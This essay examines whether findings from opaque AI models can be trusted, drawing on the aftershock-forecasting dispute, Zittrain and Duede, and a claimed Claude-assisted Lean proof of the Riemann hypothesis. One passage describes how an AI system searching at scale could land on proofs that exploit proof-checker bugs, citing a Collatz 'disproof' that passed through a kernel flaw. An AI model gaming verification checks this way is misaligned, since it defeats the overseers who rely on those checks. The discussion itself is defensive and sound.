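# Trusting and using findings from AI systems that nobody understands

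## Opaque models and unexplained findings

People now use results from artificial intelligence systems without knowing why those results hold. A neural network can pick out a chemical that kills bacteria, forecast next week's weather or point to a new mathematical relation, and its builders may be unable to explain any of these outputs. An opaque model is a system whose steps from input to output are too many or too tangled for a person to follow as reasons. An unexplained finding is a result for which no human can say why it holds, whether or not anyone has checked it.

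Verifying a result means establishing that it is correct, by proof, experiment, measurement or track record. Understanding it means being able to say why it holds, when it would fail and what else follows from it. Doctors often rely on results that have been verified but not understood. Philosophers, lawyers and scientists disagree about how much this should worry people now that machines supply so many results.

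### How a network stores what it has learned

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers in it. The smallest possible network has a single unit, or neuron, and seismology supplies a good specimen. Large earthquakes set off smaller ones, and seismologists would like to know where these aftershocks will strike. Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, scored each patch of ground near a large earthquake with this formula:

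p = 1 / (1 + e^−(10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ r + 1.16 log₁₀ d))

Here r is the distance from the patch to the ruptured fault and d is how far the two sides of the fault slipped past each other, both in metres. The score p runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means aftershocks are more likely. After a slip of one metre, a patch 10 kilometres away scores 0.71 and a patch 100 kilometres away scores 0.19. The numbers that multiply the inputs, −2.32 and 1.16, are called weights.

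Anyone can use these weights to explain a prediction. The weight of −2.32 means that each tenfold increase in distance cuts the odds of an aftershock to about a tenth, for every patch and every earthquake. If a resident asks why her town got a low score, the answer is that it lies far from the fault.

A larger network chains many such units together. In the usual vocabulary, given by Müller (2025) in *Deep opacity in AI*, data enter at an input layer, pass through one or more hidden layers and leave at an output layer, and a network with more than one hidden layer is called "deep". *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*, by DeVries, Viégas and colleagues, had applied a deep network to the same problem in 2018. That network takes 12 numbers describing the change of stress in a patch of ground and passes them through six layers of 50 units. Each unit multiplies each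 input from the previous layer by its own weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The first layer has 650 adjustable numbers, the next five have 2,550 each and the output has 51, for a total of 13,451.

No person picks these numbers. Training sets them, in a loop:

1. Software fills the network with random weights.
2. It runs the network on examples whose right answers are already known, such as past earthquakes.
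3. A loss function turns the gap between the network's outputs and the right answers into a single number, which is larger the worse the outputs are.
4. Backpropagation, which is the chain rule of calculus applied layer by layer, gives the effect on the loss of a slight change in each weight.
5. The software moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and goes back to step 2.

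Students in a first machine learning course often write the training loop themselves. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) therefore places the opacity in the trained network, not in the training procedure. When the loop ends, the list of weights is all the network has learned.

The philosopher Eamon Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, grants that a deep network is fully transparent in a mathematical sense, since anyone with the file can inspect every weight and recompute every output. But people don't know how to translate the weights into statements about earthquakes. In the one-neuron formula, the inputs have names and each weight has the same effect everywhere. A unit in the third hidden layer has no name, and its inputs are mixtures of mixtures. Raising one of its weights may raise the score for one patch of ground and lower it for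 the next, depending on what the other units are doing. Even the order of the units carries no information, since the 50 units of a hidden layer can be shuffled, with their connections, into any of about 3 × 10⁶⁴ orders without changing the outputs. So the resident who asks why her town got a low score could receive all 13,451 numbers and a correct record of every multiplication, and still have no answer. Interpretability research tries to find out what a trained network computes internally, because people can't learn this by reading the weights.

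### Opaque to whom, and about what

The standard definition of opacity comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who was writing about computer simulations. In a 2004 passage quoted in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder 2026), he called simulations epistemically opaque because most of their steps are "not open to direct inspection and verification". In 2009 he gave an exact definition, on which a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if and only if the person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". An element is epistemically relevant if it bears on whether one is entitled to believe the result. Humphreys also defined a stronger notion, essential opacity, for cases where the person could never know all those elements, given the kind of creature he or she is.

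Humphreys's definition makes opacity relative to a person. Müller builds on this by distinguishing three grades. In shallow opacity, the person affected doesn't know the explanation but could be told it. For example, a bank customer may not know why her card application failed, but the bank could find out and tell her. In standard opacity, the experts don't know either. In deep opacity, they couldn't find out even with their best efforts. Humphreys's definition also sets a high bar for transparency, because it counts a process as opaque to anyone who doesn't know all the relevant facts about it. Hardly anyone who looks through a microscope knows every relevant fact about its optics, yet biologists trust microscopes. Opacity in Humphreys's sense is therefore not enough on its own to justify distrust.

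Humphreys defined opacity for processes, and discussions of AI often conflate understanding a process with understanding its result. *The Legibility Problem*, an early 2026 essay from Asimov Press, uses "interpretability" for understanding what happens inside the model and "legibility" for how far a person can follow what comes out. The essay's example of a poorly understood result is metformin, a diabetes drug that was found without any opaque model. Patients have taken it for over 70 years, although its mechanism is still not fully known. The reverse happens when an opaque network leads mathematicians to a theorem that any specialist can follow. Both kinds of understanding fail with the strongest chess engines, and players study the recommended moves because the engines win.

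Progress in explaining a model need not bring progress in explaining what it found, or vice versa. Suppose interpretability researchers fully decoded the aftershock network and found that it was indirectly computing the distance to the fault. They would then know why the network gives its scores, but no more than before about why aftershocks cluster near faults.

### What a held-out test measures

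People who cannot follow how a network reaches its answers usually rely on a held-out test, which measures how often the network is right on data kept back from training. Researchers in the aftershock study trained their network on more than 131,000 pairs of earthquakes and aftershocks and tested it on another 30,000 or more, the Science Media Centre reported. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patch with aftershocks scores higher than a randomly chosen patch without any. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1. The network reached 0.85, and the established physical theory reached 0.58. The network's AUC makes it sound more useful in practice than it is. When Mignan and Broccardo reran the network, only 5.4 percent of the patches that scored above 0.5 had had aftershocks.

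In symbols, a held-out test estimates

R(f) = E[L(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P,

which is the average loss L of the network f over cases drawn from a distribution P, where x is the input and y the right answer. The held-out cases usually come from the same source as the training cases, so they share the same P. If the network later meets cases from some other distribution Q, its average loss there is a different quantity and the test has not measured it. A difference between the cases a model was trained and tested on and those it meets in use is a distribution shift. A related trouble is the shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no stable link to what is being predicted. Since held-out data from the same source contain the same pattern, a network that relies on a shortcut can pass with a high mark. Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025), in *How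 deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, give these two reasons for denying that success on held-out data guarantees success in use.

The test can also go wrong in the setting where the model was developed, if some of the held-out data leak into training. Rajiv Shah, a data scientist, suspected that this had happened in the aftershock study. He gives two reasons in *Issues with Deep Learning of Aftershocks by DeVries*. The network scored higher on the test data than on its training data, the reverse of what would be expected, and he could get similar results from 1,500 rows of data where the original study had used 4.7 million. Synced (2019) reported that Phoebe DeVries and Brendan Meade, two of the study's four authors, rejected his concerns as having no scientific foundation.

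### Intellectual debt

The best-known case for caution comes from Jonathan Zittrain (2022), in *Intellectual Debt*, a scholar of law and technology, who published a version of it in *The New Yorker* in 2019. He begins with the leaflet in a box of Provigil, a drug that keeps people awake. Under "Mechanism of Action" the leaflet gives the way in which modafinil, the active ingredient, promotes wakefulness as unknown. Regulators approved it all the same, because a drug that passes its trials can be approved before anyone knows how it works. Aspirin is his example of an answer that waited a century for its explanation: he dates the discovery to 1897 and the explanation to 1995. (The second date is open to dispute. John Vane showed in 1971 that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, and which finding counts as the explanation depends on how much one wants explained.)

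Zittrain uses the term "intellectual debt" for what builds up when people use answers without knowing why they work. He does not object to the practice itself. He writes that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because its mechanism was unknown, and that an unexplained success can show researchers where to look for a theory. But he has three worries about machine learning spreading the trial-and-error pattern of drug discovery to a great many other fields at once.

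The first is undetected error. Someone who has only a run of good answers, with no theory to explain them, doesn't know where a system is likely to stop working. Zittrain's evidence is the adversarial example, an input deliberately altered to fool a network. Students at MIT changed the pixels of a cat photograph so slightly that it looked the same, yet Google's image classifier labelled it guacamole with complete confidence. They also made a plastic turtle that the classifier took for a rifle from every angle. These were deliberate attacks on the image classifiers of 2018, but undetected error is a worry even without an attacker. Zittrain compares the user of a consistently accurate system to a chicken that has learned that the farmer always brings feed. As the system takes over, institutions also remove the people who used to judge such cases by hand, who were the most likely to notice a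 mistake.

Zittrain's second worry is about unexplained systems that interact. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found an ordinary used textbook about flies on Amazon for just over $1.7 million. Each day one seller set its price at 99.83 percent of a rival's, while the rival set its own at 127.059 percent of the first seller's. Together the two rules raised both prices by about 27 percent a day, enough to take a $100 book past $1.7 million in six weeks. Each rule was reasonable on its own. Zittrain concedes that the sellers surely used no sophisticated machine learning, so the episode is only an analogy. It is still useful because Eisen could work out both rules from a few days of prices, which he could hardly have done with two opaque models. Zittrain sees the same problem in medicine, where the number of tests needed to find harmful interactions grows rapidly as drugs with unknown mechanisms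 multiply. Ten drugs can be taken in 1,013 combinations of two or more.

His third worry, which he considers the most profound, is that prediction will displace theory. Companies hold much of the data, and they may be satisfied with answers that work. If funders also reward answers, academics will stop looking for explanations in order to get funding. He supports this only with some articles about research funding and a protein researcher's complaint that conceptual papers bring far less prestige than large data sets. A claim about the direction of all science needs more evidence than that. One could check it by seeing what scientists do after a network has given them an answer.

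Zittrain wants a public "balance sheet" that records where institutions rely on unexplained answers. He also suggests that owners of widely used systems deposit their data and algorithms where academics can study them. These measures are unnecessary for a pizza recipe but important for predictions about people's health.

### Discovery and justification

Duede thinks that philosophers who worry about opacity have paid too little attention to how scientists use networks. He relies on a distinction that goes back to Hans Reichenbach in 1938. The context of discovery covers how somebody comes by an idea, and the context of justification covers the grounds on which anyone should accept it. August Kekulé claimed to have found the structure of benzene in a dream, an example that Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, uses to make the same point. Chemists did not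 need to examine the dream, since they could test the structure. Duede's argument, slightly rearranged, is this:

1. Opacity stops people from assessing the reasons behind a network's output.
2. This matters to the justification of a claim only if those reasons are supposed to supply it.
3. In some research the output only tells scientists where to look, and they justify what they find there by other means.
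4. So in such research opacity does no harm to the justification of the finding.

He supports the third premise with two examples, and the better one is about knots. A mathematical knot is a closed loop of string in space. Mathematicians tell knots apart using invariants, quantities that stay the same however one pulls the string. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) compares them to fingerprints. One invariant, the signature σ, comes from algebra. Others come from geometry. For most knots, the space around the string has a natural curved ("hyperbolic") shape, and its volume and other measurements are invariants. Mathematicians had thought the algebraic and geometric invariants might be connected, but no one knew how.

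In 2021 Alex Davies and colleagues looked for the connection. They collected the signature and 12 geometric invariants of 2.7 million knots and trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the signature from the geometry. It was right 78 percent of the time on held-out knots, compared with 25 percent by chance, so some relation had to exist. To find it, they measured how sharply the loss responded to a small change in each input, averaged over all the examples. Three inputs stood out, all describing the surface of a thin tube around the knot. Two are the real and imaginary parts of a number μ, which records one trip around the tube the short way. The third is a number λ, which records a trip the long way.

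From there the mathematicians worked by hand. They combined the three numbers into a new invariant, slope(K) = Re(λ/μ), plotted it against the signature and saw a near-straight line. Their first guess at the exact relation was wrong. They suspected that a certain class of knots would break it, generated about 36,000 knots of that class, and revised the statement. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (2021) contains the theorem that they finally proved. There is a constant c such that, for every hyperbolic knot K,

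|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

where vol is the volume of the space around the knot and inj measures how narrow that space gets at its tightest place. The proof does not mention the network. Had the mathematicians got the idea from a dream, the theorem would be exactly as secure.

One might object that measuring the influence of each input was already a small piece of interpretability, so the success depended partly on looking inside the network. Duede replies that the inputs were never hidden, and that the team could have found the important ones by trying out combinations. This seems right, since 12 inputs give only 220 sets of three, but it also shows how little the network had to contribute. According to Ernest Davis's review of the work, *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021), the machine learning established that three particular measurements largely predict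 the signature, and humans did everything else. That supports Duede's argument, but it means that in his clearest case, the mathematicians got from the network a short list of quantities they already knew.

His second example is the aftershock network. By his account, geophysicists learned from its score of 0.85 that their theory, which scored 0.58, had left something out. They then compared the network's maps with maps of known physical quantities and found that a few of these quantities, including the maximum change in shear stress, accounted for nearly all of its predictions. The improved theory is supported by physics and by its own fit to the data, so accepting it doesn't require trusting the network.

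The history does not support Duede here. Mignan and Broccardo point out that members of the same team had published those quantities in 2017, before the network, with an AUC of about 0.85. A single neuron given any one of them matches the deep network with 2 adjustable numbers instead of 13,451, and the distance-and-slip formula does slightly better, at 0.86. Mignan and Broccardo published this criticism as *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction* (2019) in *Nature*, where the original study had appeared. Meade replied there, and Mignan, in *Forecasting aftershocks*, still held that the field was back to square one. Duede's paper, published three years later, does not discuss the exchange.

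The logic of Duede's argument still holds, since the stress quantities are judged by their own record, whatever one thinks of the network. But the example no longer shows an opaque model leading scientists to anything new. *Nature* had in effect used Duede's distinction when it declined to correct the study after Shah's complaint. According to Towards Data Science's *Stand Up for Best Practices*, the journal answered that the researchers were seeking insight into the natural world, not the details of algorithm design. That answer was too quick, because if a network's high score is the reason for looking somewhere, a fault in the test weakens that reason.

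Curtis-Trudel and colleagues build on this to qualify Duede's view. On their account, an idea is worth pursuing to the extent that what scientists can expect to learn outweighs the time, money and labour they can expect to spend. An opaque model can increase what they expect to learn or reduce what they expect to spend. It can also make a poor idea look plausible, or make it so easy to follow up that people do so just because they can. These errors, which they call "illusions of pursuitworthiness", can waste a year of a laboratory's work without leading anyone to believe anything false.

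Duede also limits his claim. When the output is itself the finding, as with a predicted protein structure or a diagnosis, he agrees with the pessimists that opacity is a problem, and he thinks success on held-out data usually falls short of what a scientific discipline demands. Doboszewski and Elder are more hopeful about such cases. They argue that astronomers can rely on an opaque method without opening it if other methods independently check its results. For Mo, the knot theorem is a special case because mathematics has proof. Researchers in other fields rely on being able to question a colleague who has a reputation to lose, and AI agents have no such reputation. Mo would make up for this by automatically recording everything an agent does.

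### Where the two arguments can be tested

Zittrain and Duede disagree less than it first appears. Modafinil should satisfy Duede, because clinical trials justified prescribing it regardless of where the idea for the compound came from. It still bothers Zittrain, because the trials showed that the drug works in the people who took part, but not what it does in other people or alongside the next new drug. So how widely a finding can be trusted depends a good deal on which cases the independent check covers. The proof of the knot theorem covers every hyperbolic knot, while a laboratory test covers only the conditions in the laboratory and a track record covers only past cases.

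Duede's argument also depends on someone actually checking what the model suggests. A few mathematicians could manage to prove one theorem about knots. But if a model produces thousands of candidates, or a proof too long for anyone to read, people may start to treat its suggestions as findings. They would then be using the model in the context of justification without having noticed. Whether they do this depends on practice in laboratories, hospitals and journals, and an argument about the logic of justification can't settle it.

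To support his first worry, Zittrain needs examples of errors that passed the usual checks but that an explanation would have caught. If held-out tests and trials catch nearly all errors, that worry is reduced to an occasional surprise. For his second, he needs real failures among interacting models, since a pair of pricing rules on Amazon is not enough. On the third, aspirin and the knot theorem count against him because people later found the explanations, though these may have been easy cases. Zittrain also takes up the philosopher David Weinberger's suggestion that some regularities in nature could be predictable without being reducible to any theory a person could grasp. People could never explain such regularities, and would have to choose between using the answer unexplained and doing without it.

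## A claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis too long to read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a four-page note claiming a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had worked with Claude, the company's AI model, and published the proof only as about 17 million lines of computer code. Alpöge admitted that he had not mastered the proof, but within a day other people had checked the code and declared the proof correct. Duede's defence of opaque models does not cover cases like this, where the output is itself the finding.

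### What the hypothesis states

The hypothesis concerns the prime numbers, which thin out among the whole numbers in a way that looks irregular up close and regular from a distance. Bernhard Riemann studied them in 1859 through the zeta function. When s is greater than 1, this function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and there is exactly one way to extend it to a differentiable function on all complex numbers except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2, so that they lie on a single line in the complex plane.

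He also found a formula for the number of primes in which each of these zeros adds a ripple, and a zero with a larger real part adds a larger ripple. If they all lie on the line, the ripples are as small as they can be. Mathematicians then have, as Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains, the best possible control over how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. Write π(x) for the number of primes up to x and li(x) for the standard estimate, the integral of 1/ln t from 0 to x. The hypothesis implies that

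|π(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln x / (8π) for all x ≥ 2,657.

There are 50,847,534 primes below a billion. The estimate is too high by 1,701, and the bound would allow an error of about 26,000.

Computers had already confirmed the hypothesis for more than ten trillion zeros, but number theorists have good reason to want more than a long list of confirmed cases. The function li(x), which estimates the number of primes up to x, has been too high for every x that anyone has tried, yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is too low for infinitely many others.

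### What Alpöge claimed

Alpöge claimed a proof of both the ordinary Riemann hypothesis and a generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions. These are relatives of the zeta function used to study particular kinds of primes, such as those ending in 7. He expects the method to work for other families of functions but has not claimed that it does.

By Alpöge's account, he supplied the direction and Claude supplied much of the mathematics. They started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a setting that resembles the whole numbers but is easier to work in. Stepanov counted points by building an auxiliary function that vanishes many times over at each of them. A function of limited complexity can't vanish too often, so there can't be too many points. Showing that a function vanishes many times over involves differentiating it, and there is no obvious way to differentiate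 a whole number. Alpöge and Claude replaced the derivatives with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. Claude proposed the chain's length, √X for counting primes up to X, and Alpöge expects this to astonish other mathematicians. He writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". For the parts where Claude was the expert, he paraphrased a machine-written summary that he warns "might make zero sense".

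Alpöge released only code because he thought a written-out version would be unreadable. Many news reports repeated his remark that he had generated a version more than 250,000 pages long. Three days later he said he had been joking, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

The claim also came the week Anthropic went public. Alpöge calls the timing horrible and rejects the cynical explanation. Outsiders can't judge his motives, but they don't need to, because checking his proof doesn't require trusting him, Claude or Anthropic.

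### How a proof assistant checks a proof

Alpöge's code is written in Lean, a proof assistant, which is software in which a proof is written as code and checked step by step. Lean relies on a correspondence between proofs and programs. Programming languages sort data into types. The number 3 has the type ℕ of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), and a compiler rejects a program that passes a piece of text to a function that needs a number. In Lean a statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is a piece of data of that type. The ways of building data then match the ways of building proofs:

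- A proof of "A and B" is a pair, made of a proof of A and a proof of B.
- A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.
- A proof of "every n has property P" is a function that takes any n and returns a proof that this n has P.

For example, a proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a function that takes a pair and returns it with its two parts swapped. To check the proof, the software only has to confirm that the function returns data of the right type, whatever A and B are about. A false statement is a type with no members, so nobody can write a program that produces a member of it.

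People and machines write Lean proofs with many shortcuts. A large part of Lean, the elaborator, expands these into proof terms, which are long expressions in a very plain language. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks every term against a fixed list of rules. *Lean* (Subramanian, 2026), a set of notes from a lecture at MIT, describes the kernel as trusted and the proof terms as untrusted. If Claude guesses wrongly or the elaborator has a bug, the kernel should reject the resulting term.

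All this reasoning starts from axioms. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, uses three. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another makes things equal once somebody has declared them equivalent. The third is a form of the axiom of choice, which allows picking a member from any collection that has one. An author can add further axioms, or leave a hole in a proof by writing "sorry". noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that a single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on and so exposes such additions.

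A computer checks each step of a proof separately, so length is much less of an obstacle to computer checking than to human reading. Williams (2026) wrote in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the code came to 175,187 files, probably more Lean than humans had ever written. A kernel called nanoda still checked the exported proof in about 28 minutes, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

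On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities officially expressed "full confidence" in the proof in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), endorsed by the Lean Focused Research Organisation, the non-profit that develops Lean. The signatories applied four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days before Alpöge's announcement: the formal statement is the right one, the code compiles, it proves exactly that statement, and the proof is valid. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. The joint statement covers only the ordinary hypothesis, but Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also covers the generalised one. Using his computers at the University of Waterloo, he found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend, and no axioms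 beyond the usual three.

### What people still have to trust

A kernel can only verify that a piece of code proves a formal statement. People still have to trust the statement, the definitions it uses, the axioms and the kernel.

A small example shows how a valid proof can establish the wrong thing. Every function in Lean has to return a value for every input. There is no −1 among the natural numbers, so Lean's subtraction on them gives 2 − 3 = 0. Division by zero also gives 0. Now consider this claim:

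For all natural numbers a and b, if a < b, then 1 / (a − b) = 0.

The proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose that a < b.
2. Then a − b = 0, by the convention for subtraction.
3. So 1 / (a − b) = 1 / 0 = 0, by the convention for division.

The kernel correctly accepts this, but a reader who takes the formula as ordinary arithmetic and puts in a = 2 and b = 3 gets −1 = 0. Lean's minus and division signs stand for functions that differ slightly from the familiar ones, so there is no contradiction in Lean. For example, the rule x / x = 1 is a theorem in Lean only with the added condition that x is not 0.

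The same convention affects the Riemann hypothesis. The zeta function has no value at 1, so Lean assigns it one. If that value had been 0, Lean's zeta function would have had a spurious zero off the line, and a careless formal version of the hypothesis would have been false. Mathlib's version avoids this by excluding s = 1. (The assigned value is about −0.98, so the exclusion turns out to make no difference.)

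A bad definition can be harder to notice. In May 2025, *MENTA v6* (González, 2025) announced a Lean proof, "verified without sorry", that a certain condition is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Within minutes, another Lean user replied with a line from the code whose comment described its zeta function as a stub. The kernel could not detect that the function named "zeta" was not the Riemann zeta function.

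This happened with a real open problem, Erdős problem 124. It starts with a set of bases d, such as 3, 4 and 7, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1 (here, 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1). The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of these bases, with each power used at most once. In late 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave a formal version to Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, and it returned a Lean proof. But the formal version counted 1 as the zeroth power of each base. Erdős and three co-authors had left the 1s out in 1996, which makes the problem harder, though Erdős omitted this restriction when he posed the problem elsewhere.

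The proof is short when the 1s are included. It takes the powers in increasing order. If the next power is x, the smaller powers of a base d add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1), so the smaller powers of all the bases together add up to at least x − 1. If those powers can already make every total up to their sum, adding x leaves no gap, and repeating this step reaches every whole number. Without the 1s, the same estimate for 3, 4 and 7 gives only x − 4, so the argument fails. Aristotle's proof was correct, but the hard problem remained open.

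The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is much safer. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described it more than a year before the proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have made it easier to prove. Mathlib also contains proofs that its zeta function equals Riemann's sum wherever the sum converges, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, so a mathematician can be sure it is the right one without reading its long definition. Head Topics reported that Andrew Sutherland of MIT also checked whether the new theorem yields other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

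That leaves the kernel, which has had bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, eventually gives 1. The file contained no holes, but it passed only because of a bug in how the kernel handled certain nested types. The developers fixed the bug an hour after a colleague reported it, according to a postmortem quoted on Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The trick worked even with comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted authors, according to the release notes from Lean (2026). A week earlier, Lean (2026) had announced a fix for another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with help from an OpenAI model.

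### Earlier proofs that needed a computer

Mathematicians have been arguing about computer proofs for 50 years. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and used a computer to check them. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that nobody could check such a proof by hand, so mathematicians were accepting the theorem on something like experimental evidence. Part of the difficulty was that nobody had proved that Appel and Haken's programs were correct. Georges Gonthier removed much of this doubt in 2005 by checking the whole argument in the proof assistant Coq.

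The second well-known case was the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the one greengrocers use to stack oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 that relied on large computations. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports that twelve referees spent four years on the proof and were "99 percent sure" it was correct. Hales then started a project to check the proof by machine, which took from 2003 to 2014.

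In both cases the authors could explain the overall argument and needed the computer for a mass of detail. With the Riemann proof, the complete code came before the explanation. A closer case is from 2020, when Peter Scholze asked Lean users to check a theorem by him and Dustin Clausen because he was not entirely sure of it. But he had written out a proof for them to follow.

The number of lines is a poor guide to how hard a proof is to understand. TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* describes how Claude turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which specialists have understood for decades, into nearly as much Lean code as Alpöge released. The Riemann code also shrank quickly. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, published a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. A determined specialist could read that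 many, though Lean code seldom includes the reasons for each step.

### Is the check circular?

A kernel can check an AI's proof independently, because it has no training data and makes no guesses. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* admits that using one computer to check another sounds circular. It would be circular to ask Claude whether its own proof was right, because whatever led it to make a mistake might also lead it to overlook the mistake. Using a kernel is more like checking that 8,051 = 83 × 97 by doing the multiplication, which works the same way whether the factors came from a professor or a neural network.

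Claude played some part in the checking, because Rubinstein ran his check with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This would be a reasonable worry if his were the only check, but he published his scripts so that others could repeat the run, and Sutherland reached the same result on different machines.

A better objection is that an AI system might look for a flaw in the checker. Someone who writes a false proof by accident is unlikely to hit a rare kernel bug, but a system that makes millions of attempts and keeps whatever Lean accepts is much more likely to hit one, whether or not anyone intends it. Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture shows that a file can exploit such a bug. Hindustan Times reports that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another. This is a good reply to the worry about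 accidents, but a weaker one to the worry about deliberate or selected tricks, because Kumar also showed that one file could exploit a bug in Lean's kernel and a different bug in nanoda at the same time.

The checkers had prepared for this. In a December 2025 discussion, members of the Lean community (2025) wanted comparator to be "battle-tested" before anyone needed it. For the Riemann proof, the checkers exported the proof terms to an inert file so that malicious code couldn't interfere with the check. Two of the kernels they used, con-leche and con-ron, come with a proof that they can't accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Rubinstein reports that Sernau's shorter version then passed six kernels. A trick would have had to work on all six and survive a rewrite that removed more than 99 percent of the code. Some risk remains, because somebody has to check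 the proof about con-leche too, but it is surely smaller than the risk of error in an ordinary paper read by two referees.

### What the check establishes

The claimed proof has very strong formal verification but no institutional recognition yet. By the end of November nobody had documented a serious error in it, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. In December the Clay Mathematics Institute had still not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for a solution. Its president told the BBC that the prize rules came from "a pre-AI era", International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026) reported. The rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

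Human understanding is further behind. The 22 November version of Rubinstein's guide for the zeta function, which he wrote with three AI systems, was 265 pages long. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen intermediate statements and proves none of them outright. Accounts of 1,155 and 1,687 pages followed, but AI systems produced much of the text and no independent person has reviewed them in full. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) reported that Olga Holtz of Berkeley posted a six-page note on the central idea on 2 December. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told the Associated Press that he trusts the computer because it is far pickier than he is. Head Topics' version of the report, *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as answering "Not yet" when asked whether he understands the proof.

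Even so, mathematicians can already use the result. Many theorems assume the generalised Riemann hypothesis, and those that need it only for Dirichlet L-functions now hold without that assumption. For example, Gary Miller's fast 1976 test for prime numbers is now guaranteed to work. Christopher Hooley's 1967 theorem about Artin's conjecture on primitive roots needs the hypothesis for a different family of functions, so it is still conditional. Someone who doesn't understand the proof can work this out by comparing the formal statements. Zittrain's first worry, that an unexplained answer will stop working in some new situation, hardly applies to a theorem that covers every case. But people can't yet learn from the proof why the hypothesis is true, or get a good sense of which other problems the method could solve. Mathematicians usually want these from a proof at least as much as they want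 to know whether the result is true.

Few other fields could have a check like this. It requires a claim that people can state exactly in advance, axioms they already accept, and a finished argument from the axioms to the claim. Engineers come close when they prove properties of chip designs, and French researchers have used similar methods to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits (Mehta, *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*). But an actual device or program also depends on things outside the proof. In *Who watches the watchers* (kirancodes.me), a programmer had Claude run more than 105 million test inputs through a file-compression library verified in Lean, and it found two bugs. According to the passage quoted on jmason.ie (2026), one came from a requirement that nobody had written down and the other from the software that runs Lean programs, so the proofs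 covered neither. Medicine is much further from meeting the requirements. No one can write down axioms about bacteria and patients that prove a new molecule will cure an infection, so researchers have to test the molecule.

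## The Navier–Stokes and Aaronson–Ambainis proofs, and the work of explaining them

Two other AI-produced proofs from the autumn of 2026 came with Lean code for a computer to check and a paper for people to read. OpenAI announced the first, about the motion of fluids, on 8 September. Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a start-up, announced the second, about the limits of quantum computers, on 6 November. Few specialists seem to doubt either theorem. But specialists have learned much more from PSI's proof than from OpenAI's, and they disagree about how much that matters.

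### A fluid whose speed becomes infinite

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration to a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity, or internal friction, and f is an outside force such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. The condition ∇·u = 0 means that the fluid keeps its volume. Engineers design aircraft with these equations, but nobody knew whether a smooth motion in three dimensions always stays smooth or can blow up, meaning that the speed somewhere grows without limit within a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems in 2000.

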